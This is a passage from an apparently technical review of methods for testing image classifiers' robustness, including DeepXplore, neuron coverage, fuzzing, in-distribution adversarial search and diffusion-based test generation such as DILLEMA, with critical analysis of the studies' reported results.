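Arif and colleagues suggest checking for independence with a chi-square test, which sums the squared gaps between predicted and observed accuracy, each scaled by the variation expected from chance. With their prediction rule, the test would produce false positives. On CIFAR-10, two harmless transformations would leave accuracy at 94.7%, but the rule predicts 89.7%. With 10,000 images, that gap is about 16 standard errors, so the test would classify the two transformations as dependent. The random forest avoids this problem because it is trained on measured results for pairs.

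A better check is to count the pictures that the classifier gets right with fog alone and with motion blur alone but wrong with both together. Testing each transformation separately misses these failures. Once the tester has run the classifier on all three versions, the count needs no further runs.

### Fifty techniques compared

Testers also need to know which transformations are worth running. To find out, De Silva and colleagues compared their 50 techniques on two image search models, Amazon Titan and OpenCLIP. They used 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, 30,000 from ImageNet and 20,000 from March Networks, the company that funded the work.

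For each technique, they added one altered copy of every picture to the search database. Each search returned as many pictures as the query's class contained, and every returned picture from another class counted as a failure. They reported results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of failure with altered pictures by the odds without them. If a share $p$ of the returned pictures is wrong, the odds of failure are $p/(1-p)$. A ratio above 1 means the technique made failures more likely.

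For realism, they had LLaVA, a vision-language model, score each picture on nine criteria, such as lighting and object edges, for a total of up to 18. These are some of the results for the March Networks pictures:

| Technique | Odds ratio, Titan | Odds ratio, OpenCLIP | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer (repaints the picture in another style) | 1.28 | 1.24 | 6.4 |
| Shuffle (rearranges patches) | 1.28 | 1.24 | 2.0 |
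| SaSPA (redraws the scene with a diffusion model) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 9.6 |
| Simulated weather | 1.22 | 1.23 | 10.9 |
| Dimension reduction | 1.20 | 1.22 | 7.6 |
| Brightness | 1.05 | 1.02 | 13.0 |
| Sharpening | 1.00 | 1.03 | 13.2 |

Style transfer and shuffling cause many failures but produce unrealistic images, while sharpening produces realistic images but causes almost no failures. De Silva and colleagues combined failures, realism and stability across datasets into one score, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Weather transformations scored well under every weighting they tried. They name weather and SaSPA as the best techniques in their abstract, but weather and dimension reduction in their conclusion.

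The odds ratios for the other two datasets are hard to trust. One technique, a slight colour jitter, barely changed the models' representations of the pictures, so it should have had little effect on the failures. Its odds ratio was 1.00 on the March Networks pictures, as expected, but about 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.15 on ImageNet, which would mean that the jitter prevented most of the errors. De Silva and colleagues explain that searches with altered pictures return twice as many results. But that was also true for March Networks, and adding a near-copy of every picture should leave the share of wrong results the same. They advise readers to compare techniques only with one another, which avoids the faulty baseline.

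Even that comparison has a problem on CIFAR-10, where the program may have left the pictures practically unaltered. Shifting, brightening and warping them all left Titan's representations 99.99% similar to the originals, and the numbers of failures were almost identical. On ImageNet, the same three techniques gave similarities of 87 to 92%.

The results also provide little direct evidence about classification. A classifier succeeds on a picture if the right class gets the highest score, whereas a search here had to return hundreds of pictures from the right class. Even with unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 57% of Titan's search results were wrong. A technique could therefore worsen the search results without changing the class a classifier would choose.

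The ranking also depends on severity, because each technique was tested at only one level, and the weather setting was strong. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the similarity between OpenCLIP's representations of a picture and its altered copy to 0.29. De Silva and colleagues accept that some altered pictures may no longer show the same thing as the originals, so the failure counts are upper limits. Milder settings would not necessarily cause fewer failures, as Saxena and colleagues found with glass blur.

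LLaVA's realism scores are uncertain too. Rewording the criteria changed them by an average of 2.8 points out of 18. De Silva and colleagues had people rate 900 of the pictures and reported an average difference of 1.15 points from LLaVA's scores. But that figure compares the average scores for each of the three datasets, so it does not show that LLaVA and people agree on which pictures, or which techniques, look real.

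### Searching for small changes

Testers can also let a program search for effective combinations. Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* for robots that collect rubbish under water. They tested CLIP and BLIP, two older vision-language models, on 30 underwater photographs that BLIP had classified correctly.

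One study used six mild transformations: rotation by up to 5 degrees, zoom by up to 30% in or out, contrast adjustment, a slight loss of resolution, shear, and a sideways shift of up to 3%. It measured the size of a combination by dividing each change by its maximum and adding the results. A rotation of 3 degrees with a shift of 2% scores 3/5 + 2/3, or about 1.27.

The search had two goals: to use few transformations and to change the model's output as much as possible. It used an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II, which keeps a population of combinations, mixes and randomly changes them, and favours those that no other combination beats on both goals. The baseline chose transformations at random, using each number from one to six equally often. The table shows how often the output changed for each number of transformations. For BLIP, a change means a different count of animals, plants,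 objects or pieces of rubbish. For CLIP, it means a shift of at least 5 percentage points in the confidence for one of these categories.

| Transformations | BLIP, search | BLIP, random | CLIP, search | CLIP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92.8% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Two | 88.1% | 47.4% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Three | 77.8% | 51.4% | 16.7% | 0.3% |
| Six | 76.7% | 58.8% | 44.2% | 1.6% |

For BLIP, three quarters of the combinations the search produced contained just one transformation. Random choice needed more transformations to reach its highest rate of output changes, and even with all six it changed the output less often than the search did with one. Yousaf and colleagues also scored how well each method achieved large output changes with small alterations to each photograph. For CLIP, the search did significantly better on 16 of the 30 photographs and random choice on one. For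 BLIP, the search did significantly better on 11 and random choice on 7.

Many of these changes are not misclassifications. If CLIP's confidence in "animal" falls from 60% to 55%, its answer may stay the same. BLIP's count can change from two fish to three, and the new count may be right. Zooming in by 30% pushes objects near the edge out of the frame if the picture stays the same size, and zoom alone accounted for 38% of the BLIP changes the search found.

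No single transformation shifted CLIP's confidence by 5 points, but some pairs did. This could be simple addition rather than interaction, since two transformations that each lower confidence by 3 points would together lower it by 6. The study does show that a guided search can find milder combinations than random choice can. Other programs guide the search by the network's internal activity instead of its output.

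### Choosing corruptions for a particular use

The choice of alterations depends on how the classifier will be used. Rain, for example, can affect images from a car's camera but not X-rays. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o, choose alterations for six uses. For each use, they gave it a description and a list of 16 alterations, repeated the request ten times, and kept the alterations it picked in most runs.

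GPT-4o picked brightness and contrast changes for nearly every use and artificial clouds for satellite pictures. It never picked rain for medical scans or factory parts. All its choices agreed with the researchers' list of clearly suitable and clearly unsuitable alterations, but this test is fairly easy to pass because the list covers only obvious cases. The repeated runs are also weak evidence of whether its choices were stable, since the researchers had set GPT-4o to give its most likely answer each time.

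A bigger weakness is that the request didn't mention testing. It addressed GPT-4o as an expert in data augmentation and asked which augmentations would be useful. Some of the reasons GPT-4o gave were about training. For example, it recommended mirroring faces to make the dataset more diverse. That may be good advice for training, but a tester needs to know what the camera will encounter.

The chosen alterations revealed differences that accuracy on ordinary pictures does not show. Koddenbrock and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, three models from 2021 to 2023 that match pictures to class names. The table shows two of the six uses. Accuracy is averaged over classes. Corruption error is relative to CLIP's, and lower is better.

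| Model | Driving, accuracy on unaltered pictures | Driving, corruption error | Facial expressions, accuracy on unaltered pictures | Facial expressions, corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 86% | 1.05 | 65% | 1.20 |
| SigLIP | 80% | 1.09 | 58% | 1.14 |
| CLIP | 74% | 1.00 | 60% | 1.00 |

CLIP had the lowest corruption error on both driving and face images, although ALIGN was the most accurate on unaltered images in both cases. CLIP was the least accurate of the three models on unaltered driving images. On faces, even slight noise reduced ALIGN's accuracy to near chance.

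A tester could have found much of this without labels, because the share of predictions that changed under an alteration rose as accuracy fell. The correlations ranged from −0.79 to −1.00 across the six uses.

It is less clear that tailoring the list of alterations helped reveal weaknesses. Koddenbrock and colleagues did not compare their list with a general set of corruptions, and one such set, ImageNet-C, also includes the kind of noise that exposed ALIGN's weakness. They also applied each alteration separately, so their driving test would not detect a model that handles rain or motion blur alone but fails when they occur together.

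## Searching for altered images that fail

A fixed list of alterations may omit the one that makes a particular classifier fail. A tester can instead start from a picture and use the classifier's outputs to decide how to alter it. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the best-known early program of this kind, ran several networks on the same picture and altered it step by step until the networks classified it differently.

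### How DeepXplore alters a picture

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same task, and Pei and colleagues used three for each dataset. For ImageNet these were VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The program takes an unlabelled seed image that all three networks put in the same class $c$, say "car". It picks one network, $j$, at random, and looks for a change that lowers this network's probability for "car" while the others keep theirs high. In other words, it tries to increase

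$$\mathrm{obj}_1(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, and $\lambda_1$ sets how much the change in network $j$ counts. Suppose $\lambda_1$ is 1, network $j$ gives "car" a probability of 0.9, and the others give it 0.8 and 0.85. The objective is then 0.8 + 0.85 − 0.9 = 0.75. If an alteration lowers the three probabilities to 0.3, 0.75 and 0.8, the objective rises to 1.25.

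A second term rewards the program for using parts of the network that earlier test images left idle. A neuron is a single unit inside a network that outputs one number, $f_n(x)$. DeepXplore picks a neuron $n$ that has stayed inactive so far and adds its output to the objective:

$$\mathrm{obj}(x) = \mathrm{obj}_1(x) + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

The program then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the objective. It removes the part of the gradient that would break the rules for altering images, changes the picture by one small step, and runs all the networks again. When network $j$ and the others give different answers, the program saves the picture, records which neurons it activated, and moves on to the next seed.

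Pei and colleagues allowed three kinds of alteration. The first simulates a change in lighting by brightening or darkening every pixel by the same amount, and the gradient determines only which of the two happens. The second changes only one small rectangle, as if something were covering part of the lens. The third imitates dirt on the lens with several tiny patches that can only get darker.

The lighting rule lets only one number vary, so a tester could try every brightness level, much as Engstrom and colleagues tried every rotation on a grid. A gradient is more useful for the rectangles, which can go anywhere and contain many pixels.

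### Disagreement instead of a label

Software testers have long used differential testing, which compares programs that should behave the same way. If two compilers translate the same program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler probably has a bug, and the tester doesn't need to know the right result. Similarly, if two networks classify an image as a car and a third classifies it as a face, at least one is wrong.

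Disagreement among the networks doesn't show which one is wrong. The seeds have no labels, so all three networks may have misclassified the original picture, and the one that changed its answer may now be right.

DeepXplore also cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues thought this would rarely matter, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But their three ImageNet networks were trained on the same photographs, and VGG-16 and VGG-19 have almost the same design. If overturned buses are rare in those photographs, all three networks may misclassify one in the same way, and DeepXplore would miss the error.

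The search can also fail when the networks are too similar. DeepXplore took an average of 257 steps to find a disagreement between two small digit classifiers whose training sets differed by 10,000 images, but found none within 1,000 steps when the training sets differed by only one image.

### Neuron coverage

The second term in the objective comes from an old idea in software testing. If a program fails only when its input is one particular 32-bit number, a random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the fault. Testers therefore record which lines of a program their tests have run and aim new tests at the rest.

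Counting lines doesn't help with a neural network, because its behaviour depends on learned numbers rather than on lines of code. Ten random pictures were enough to run every line of the programs that Pei and colleagues tested. They counted neurons instead. For a set of pictures $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one picture:

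$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

The formula printed in their paper says "for all" pictures, but their explanation of the experiments makes clear that one is enough.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured coverage for eight networks after scaling each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. The original pictures covered an average of 86% of neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1% at a threshold of 0.75. This makes it hard to say what counts as thorough testing. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) cite experiments in which 25 random pictures reached nearly 100% coverage, and observe that a tester can still find new failures after that.

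### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues gave DeepXplore 2,000 seed images for each network and allowed only lighting changes. It found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for the three MNIST networks, and between 1,969 and 1,996 for the three ImageNet networks. Running on a laptop with the best step size, it found the first ImageNet disagreement in only about one second on average.

A success rate of over 98% on ImageNet depends as much on the alterations as on the networks. The lighting rule kept pixel values within the valid range but set no other limit on how bright or dark an image could become. When Harel-Canada and colleagues ran DeepXplore and DeepTest, a similar program for driving software, many of the road scenes turned completely white. The programs still labeled these images with their original steering angles, even though the road was no longer visible.

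Pei and colleagues also trained on images that the networks had classified differently. They added 100 of them to the 60,000 MNIST training images, labelled each added image by majority vote among the networks, and trained for five more rounds. They report that average accuracy was 1 to 3% higher than when they added the same number of random images or of adversarial images, which contain tiny pixel changes designed to fool a network.

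This gain is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The three networks already classified 98.3% to 99.0% of held-out digits correctly, so they could improve by at most 1.7 percentage points. A 3-point advantage on those digits would mean that the other two kinds of image had made the networks worse, or that the networks in this experiment started with lower accuracy. Majority voting can also add wrong labels, since two of the three networks may make the same mistake.

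DeepXplore did better at tracing a defect that the researchers had introduced deliberately. They mislabelled 30% of the 9s as 1s in a copy of the MNIST training set and trained a network on that copy. DeepXplore produced pictures that this network classified as 1 and a network trained on clean data classified as 9. Pei and colleagues identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images by looking for the training images most similar to these pictures. The method needs a clean network for comparison, and a developer who already has one has less need to repair the faulty network.

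### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

In three runs on MNIST, Pei and colleagues compared searches with and without the coverage term:

| Run | Disagreements without the term | Disagreements with it | Coverage without it | Coverage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by about a tenth. Pei and colleagues considered this acceptable because the term made the pictures more diverse, and a program can produce any number of near-identical failures. But they measured diversity by how much the pixels of the altered pictures differed from those of the seed. When only the lighting can change, this measures how much brighter or darker the pictures became, not whether they failed for different reasons.

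Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. They took two standard methods for finding tiny pixel changes that fool a network, and added a term that activates more neurons by evening out the outputs within a layer. They generated 2,095 sets of 100 pictures. On average, 65% of the pictures fooled the network without the added term, compared with 35% when the term had its highest weight.

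Part of this drop is expected, since a search with two goals usually does worse on one when the other gets more weight. Across 64 combinations of network, search method and threshold, the correlation between a set's coverage and the share of its pictures that fooled the network was strongly positive (above 0.7) in only two cases and negative in 33.

The threshold of 0.7 is high. For one CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6, which suggests that coverage was somewhat useful there. But for other networks the correlation was close to zero or clearly negative, so a tester couldn't rely on coverage without first checking the correlation for the network being tested.

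A program can raise neuron coverage without making the tests more varied. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 30 correctly classified pictures of each digit to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the altered pictures as 8, because pictures of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than pictures of other digits.

The measure also ignores combinations of neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A single picture containing both gives full coverage, even if the tester never tries a stop sign on an empty road. If each of $n$ neurons is either on or off, they have $2^n$ possible patterns, but the one pattern with every neuron on is enough for a perfect score.

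*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already attributed the earlier successes in finding failures mostly to the search for wrong answers rather than to high coverage. The three MNIST runs fit this view, since DeepXplore found more disagreements without its coverage term.

Some evidence supports the use of coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn only against making it the goal of a search. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-driven searches with searches that follow the gradient towards a wrong answer. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended the work. The coverage-driven searches found fewer failures, and training on their images improved the networks no more than training on the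 gradient-based images. But training on the gradient-based images did not repair the failures that the coverage-driven searches had found, so a tester who uses only gradients could miss some weaknesses.

Other researchers have tried to improve on neuron coverage. Some versions divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others measure how much a picture's activity differs from that of the training images. NLC, introduced in 2023, measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when a tester adds pictures. If two pictures make a neuron output 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two pictures with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the test set still includes the first two pictures.

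NLC avoids this by counting a picture only if it raises the score, but the score then depends on the order of the pictures. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it may be useful for guiding a search. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues still list the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

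### Four search programs compared

Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, ran four programs on the same seeds:

- **DeepHunter** applies ordinary alterations such as brightness changes and rotations, and uses coverage to decide which altered pictures to alter further.
- **DeepFault** finds neurons that are more active when the network is wrong than when it is right, and changes pixels to activate them.
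- **AdvGAN** trains a generator network to produce a misleading pattern of pixel changes for any picture in one pass.
- **SinVAD** compresses pictures with a variational autoencoder and searches among the compressed versions.

The tests covered LeNet-5 on MNIST, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and EfficientNet-B3 on ImageNet, each with 1,000 seed images that the network had classified correctly. The table shows the share of seeds with at least one failing variant. The distance column uses another network to measure how different the ImageNet variants look from their seeds, where 0 means identical.

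| Program | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Distance, ImageNet | Seconds per image, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71% | 72% | 34% | 0.22 | 1,080 |
| DeepFault | 1% | 90% | 43% | 0.44 | 743 |
| AdvGAN | 99% | 84% | 32% | 0.30 | 60 |
| SinVAD | 89% | 52% | 100% | 0.94 | 540 |

SinVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is meaningless because its autoencoder could not handle large photographs and produced invalid pictures, some of them black. DeepFault scored 90% on CIFAR-10, but its pictures there were the furthest from their seeds, with a distance of 0.61 against 0.23 for DeepHunter. In general, the programs that caused more failures altered the pictures more.

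The programs made different numbers of variants, which affects the comparison. All the seeds were correctly classified, so the share of seeds with a failing variant is one minus worst-case accuracy, and it can only grow as a program tries more variants. On CIFAR-10, 6% of DeepHunter's variants failed, but 72% of its seeds had at least one failure. If every variant had an independent 6% chance of failing, a program would need about 21 variants per seed to reach 72%. For AdvGAN, the share of variants that failed equaled the share of seeds with a failure, as it would with one variant per seed.

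Mzoughi and colleagues compared four guided programs but did not include one that alters pictures at random. A tester can use their results to choose among the four, but not to tell whether any of the guidance was worth the extra time. DeepHunter took 18 minutes per picture on ImageNet.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing in 2026

DeepHunter is a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it many automatically altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the altered inputs that raise coverage and alters them again. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage measures and three ways of choosing the next seed on four datasets, for a total of 84 set-ups. The datasets were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and a set of German traffic signs. The fuzzer's alterations included fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness.

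The share of available seeds that led to any failures depended heavily on how the fuzzer chose them. It was only 7% with the method from the earlier program TensorFuzz, 65% with DeepHunter's method, and 78% with a new method that shares the effort more evenly. A long list of failures from TensorFuzz's method would therefore come from very few original pictures, and testers would learn little from it about the rest.

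The coverage measures differed mainly in speed, and the failures found with each were about equally useful for retraining. The fastest measure, which uses only the network's summary of each picture, took about 128 minutes on average. Ordinary neuron coverage took nearly nine times as long, and a version that divides each neuron's range into sections took more than two days.

Retraining on these failures raised accuracy on other fuzzed pictures by an average of 77.5 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.4 points. The gain looks so large partly because the fuzzer keeps pictures that the network gets wrong. If all the pictures set aside for the final check were of this kind, the original network's accuracy on them was zero. They also came from the same set of alterations as the new training images, and Mintun and colleagues found for ImageNet-C that a network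 can improve on alterations that resemble its training without improving much on others.

Every set-up used a coverage measure, so the experiment does not show how well fuzzing would have worked without one. The measures gave similar results, so a tester short of time should probably choose the one that is fastest to compute.

### Failures inside the training range

All these programs may produce pictures unlike the network's training images, so distribution shift could explain many of the failures. To rule this out, Madan, Pfister and colleagues made all the images for *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021) with a graphics program. They took 40 three-dimensional models from each of 11 categories and rendered every model 1,000 times under random camera and lighting settings. All objects had the same plain surface and background, so the network couldn't use either to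 identify the category.

Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it is aimed at, three for which way is up, and one for the width of the view. Another 11 numbers describe each of the one to four lights. Madan and colleagues drew the settings for the training and test images from the same fixed ranges, so they knew exactly which images the training set could have included.

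Their program, CMA-Search, starts from a correctly classified image and tries nearby settings, using an evolutionary method that concentrates on the more promising ones. It never leaves the permitted ranges and adds no noise to the image. The table shows how often it found a misclassified image near a correctly classified one:

| Network | Held-out accuracy | Failure found by moving the camera | Failure found by changing the lights |
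|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 65% |

The changes were small. For the first ResNet-18, the camera settings changed by an average of 1.8% of their range and the light settings by 6.5%. Moving the camera so little rarely hides an object, so most of these images probably still showed their class clearly.

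ResNet-18 misclassified a quarter of the random held-out images, and the search showed that most of its correct answers were fragile. The two ResNet-18 networks were one point apart in held-out accuracy but 13 points apart when the camera moved. The two networks designed to withstand shifts did better than ResNet-18 but still often failed when the camera moved, which changes the perspective as well as the object's position in the frame.

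Madan and colleagues had found many failures, but when they looked for camera and light settings where errors were especially common, they found no clear pattern that would describe a defect. Errors were not noticeably more common for upside-down objects, for example. However, their plots showed each kind of camera setting separately, so they could have missed a weakness that depends on a combination of settings.

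The researchers also tried the search on ImageNet photographs, using a network that estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different position. The search found failures for both ResNet-18 and CLIP. These examples are less certain because nobody knows the exact range of ImageNet's training images, and because the network sometimes produced blurred views that the researchers had to discard.

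### Why a held-out sample can miss a failing region

Suppose a classifier fails on every image in some region of camera settings, and a random image has probability $p$ of falling in it. The chance that $n$ random images all miss the region is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, a tester needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If the region covers 40% of the range of each of the ten camera settings, and the settings vary independently, then $p = 0.4^{10}$, or about one image in 9,500, and the tester needs about 28,600 images. A test set of 10,000 would miss the region 35% of the time. If the region covers only 20% of each range, $p$ falls to about one in ten million and the tester needs 29 million images.

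A single hit would hardly help, because a network with 75% accuracy makes 2,500 errors on a test set of 10,000 images, and this one would look like any other. Ten hits might reveal a pattern, but finding them by random sampling would take around 95,000 images on average. A guided search needs far fewer if the classifier's confidence falls as the camera approaches the region. If confidence stays high right up to the edge, it can't guide the search, which then does little better than random sampling.

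Madan and colleagues used an artificial task to show how extreme the mismatch can be. Each example was a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and all between 20 and 40 for the other. Networks classified over 99% of held-out lists correctly, but unless the training set was very large, the search found a misclassified list near almost every correctly classified one.

When each list has 100 numbers, the average of a random list from the first class is almost always between −2 and 2. A network that assigned every list with an average above 5 to the second class would get essentially every random test list right, because a random list from the first class has less than one chance in $10^{15}$ of averaging more than 5. But a list of 100 sevens also belongs to the first class, and the network would get it wrong. The training lists would not correct the mistake, since they almost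 never come near the border either.

Adding the failures to the training set did not help. Madan and colleagues added 20,000 failures to 100,000 training lists of 100 numbers each, and the search still found a failure every time. A robust network needed almost a hundred times as much training data with 100 numbers per list as with 20, and with 500 numbers even 10 million lists were not enough.

A failure can fall within the training range yet be so improbable that no user would encounter it by chance. Whether it matters depends on how the classifier is used. A camera fixed above a conveyor belt may operate for years at settings that a random sample would rarely include, and an attacker can choose an improbable input on purpose.

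## New images from generative models

A program that only moves or recolours pixels cannot show the far side of a bus or turn a wooden chair into a metal one, because the original photograph doesn't contain the necessary detail. The graphics program that Madan and colleagues used can move the camera freely, but only around objects that already have 3D models. A generative model makes up the missing detail from what it learned in training. Testers can use one to show a robin in flight, or to put a minivan in a snowy forest with snow lying on the branches instead of white specks scattered over the picture.

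Early tests of this kind used GANs. In *DILLEMA*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Mas'udi (2023) points out that such a GAN learns only one change, for example from sunny roads to snowy ones. For any other change, the tester has to collect pictures of the new conditions and train another network. With a text-guided diffusion model, the tester only has to describe the scene. But the model redraws every pixel, including the object the classifier is supposed to recognise, so the classifier may fail because the model altered the object rather than because of the snow.

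### One photograph, step by step

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, the paper that followed the thesis, built their program from three ready-made models. BLIP-2 describes pictures in words, LLaMA-2 is a language model, and ControlNet is a diffusion model that can follow an outline as well as a text. One of their examples is a photograph of a small bird:

1. BLIP-2 writes a caption, "A yellow bird on a twig."
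2. LLaMA-2 receives the caption and a description of the classifier's task, and picks out what could change without changing the correct class. The colour can change, but the bird has to stay.
3. LLaMA-2 suggests alternatives, such as blue and red.
4. LLaMA-2 writes a new caption, "A blue bird on a twig."
5. The program extracts the edges from the original photograph, and ControlNet draws a new picture that fits both the edges and the new caption.

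In the fourth step, the language model rewrites the whole sentence instead of only swapping words, to avoid contradictions. For example, if a caption describes a road in a snow-covered tundra, replacing "tundra" with "desert" gives a desert covered in snow.

The edges keep the bird in the same place and posture, so DILLEMA can change colours, materials and weather but can't change the bird's pose much. To change the pose, a tester has to generate the image from the text alone.

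The bird also shows how easily this method can make an image's label wrong. Baresi and colleagues label the picture "bird", but ImageNet has no such class. It has classes for dozens of species instead, including the goldfinch, which is yellow, and the indigo bunting, which is blue. If the method turns a goldfinch blue, the classifier could be marked wrong without being at fault.

### Why the original images caused so few errors

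For the main test, Baresi and colleagues took 25 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and made five variants of each, 125,000 in all. This took 96 hours on one graphics processor, or just under three seconds per picture. They then ran three residual networks of a design from 2015:

| Network | Errors on original images | Errors on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.26% | 53.29% |
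| ResNet-50 | 2.55% | 45.47% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.47% | 42.33% |
| Average | 3.1% | 47.0% |

From these averages, they conclude that the generated images revealed more than 15 times as many errors.

The error rates on the original images are far too low for an ordinary held-out test. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an error of 23.9% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet's validation images. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, counted an answer as right if the correct class was among a network's top three, and their residual networks still had error rates between 10% and 14%.

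Baresi and colleagues call the original images the dataset's existing test set, but they don't state whether the 25 images per class came from the training or the validation photographs, or how many guesses they allowed each network per image. Networks do better on photographs they were trained on, so using training images and allowing several guesses could together explain an error of 2.55%.

The retraining results also suggest that something differed between the measurements. ResNet-18 reportedly improved by 20.19% on the original test set after further training on the generated images. But a network that is already right 94.74% of the time can't improve by that much, whether the figure is in percentage points or relative to its earlier accuracy.

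The factor of 15 is therefore unreliable. If the networks had one guess per picture, ResNet-50's error should be compared with its usual error of about 24%, which the generated images only doubled. If they had five guesses, the correct class was missing from the top five for almost half of the generated images, which would be surprising for pictures that still clearly show their class.

### What the adjustment to 38.9% corrects

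Baresi and colleagues accept that some of the generated pictures no longer showed the right object. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 100 pictures that ResNet-18 had misclassified, and the workers considered 82.7% of them valid. Multiplying the 47.0% error rate by 0.827 gives an adjusted rate of 38.9%.

The adjustment applies ResNet-18's share of valid failures to all three networks. A picture without the right object will usually count as an error for every network, so invalid pictures probably make up a larger share of the stronger networks' failures. The effect here is small, since subtracting the same number of invalid pictures from each network's errors instead gives an average of 37.8%.

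A bigger problem is that the adjustment conflicts with another check in the same study. Workers also judged 300 random generated pictures and found that 299 had kept their label. But ResNet-18 failed on 53.3% of all the generated pictures. If 17.3% of those failures were invalid, then at least 9.2% of all the pictures were invalid, or about 28 out of 300, while the workers found only one. Workers answered a different type of question in each check, which may explain some of the difference.

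Even if all the labels are correct, classifiers may fail on these images because ControlNet gives feathers or fur a slightly unnatural texture that doesn't bother people but causes errors in networks trained on photographs. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and argue that it is probably small because people recognised the pictures so well. But people also recognise birds in paintings, which many networks have trouble classifying.

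The study lacks a simple control in which ControlNet redraws each photograph from its original caption. The bird would stay yellow, so any new errors would come from the redrawing. Only errors beyond that number could be due to the change of colour or weather.

The failures were also concentrated on particular photographs. All five variants failed for 33% of them, and none failed for 25%. If every variant had an independent 47% chance of failing, these shares would be about 2% and 4%. The cause must usually be something the five variants have in common, such as the class, the caption or the edges. Either a classifier that often misclassifies a certain species or a diffusion model that can't draw that species would produce this pattern.

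The same uncertainty affects DILLEMA's test on simulated street scenes, in which a network had to label what each pixel shows. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 38% on pavements, but only from 99% to 90% on roads. Workers had confirmed that the roads and vehicles survived the redrawing, but nobody asked them about the pavements.

### From a single failure to a described defect

A developer can't tell what to fix from a list of some 60,000 misclassified pictures, so Wiles and colleagues looked for a short description of the conditions under which a classifier fails, and then tested that description on new pictures. They used Imagen, a diffusion model from Google, and Flamingo, a model that writes captions.

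In one case, Imagen generated images from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" until ResNet-50 had misclassified 20 of them as bees. Flamingo then captioned those 20 images. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background. Imagen generated new images of flies from that caption, and the program measured how often ResNet-50 failed on them.

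For a class $y$ and a description $z$, the program looks for cases in which

$$P(C(x) \neq y \mid y, z) > P(C(x) \neq y \mid y)$$

The left side is the failure rate on pictures that fit the description, and the right side is the rate on ordinary pictures of the class. Comparing the two shows whether a failure is systematic or due to chance. If ResNet-50 had misclassified one picture by chance, it would fail on new pictures generated from the same caption no more often than on ordinary ones.

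The program then shortens the caption. It tests each sentence separately, keeps the one that causes the most failures and removes its adjectives. For the fly, "it is on a flower" was enough to cause failures. The table shows this result and two others. An answer counts as a failure only if none of the top three classes is the correct class or a close relative.

| Class and description | All failures | Mistaken for | Rate of this mistake |
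|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.48% | bee | 0.0014% |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | bee | 0.72% |
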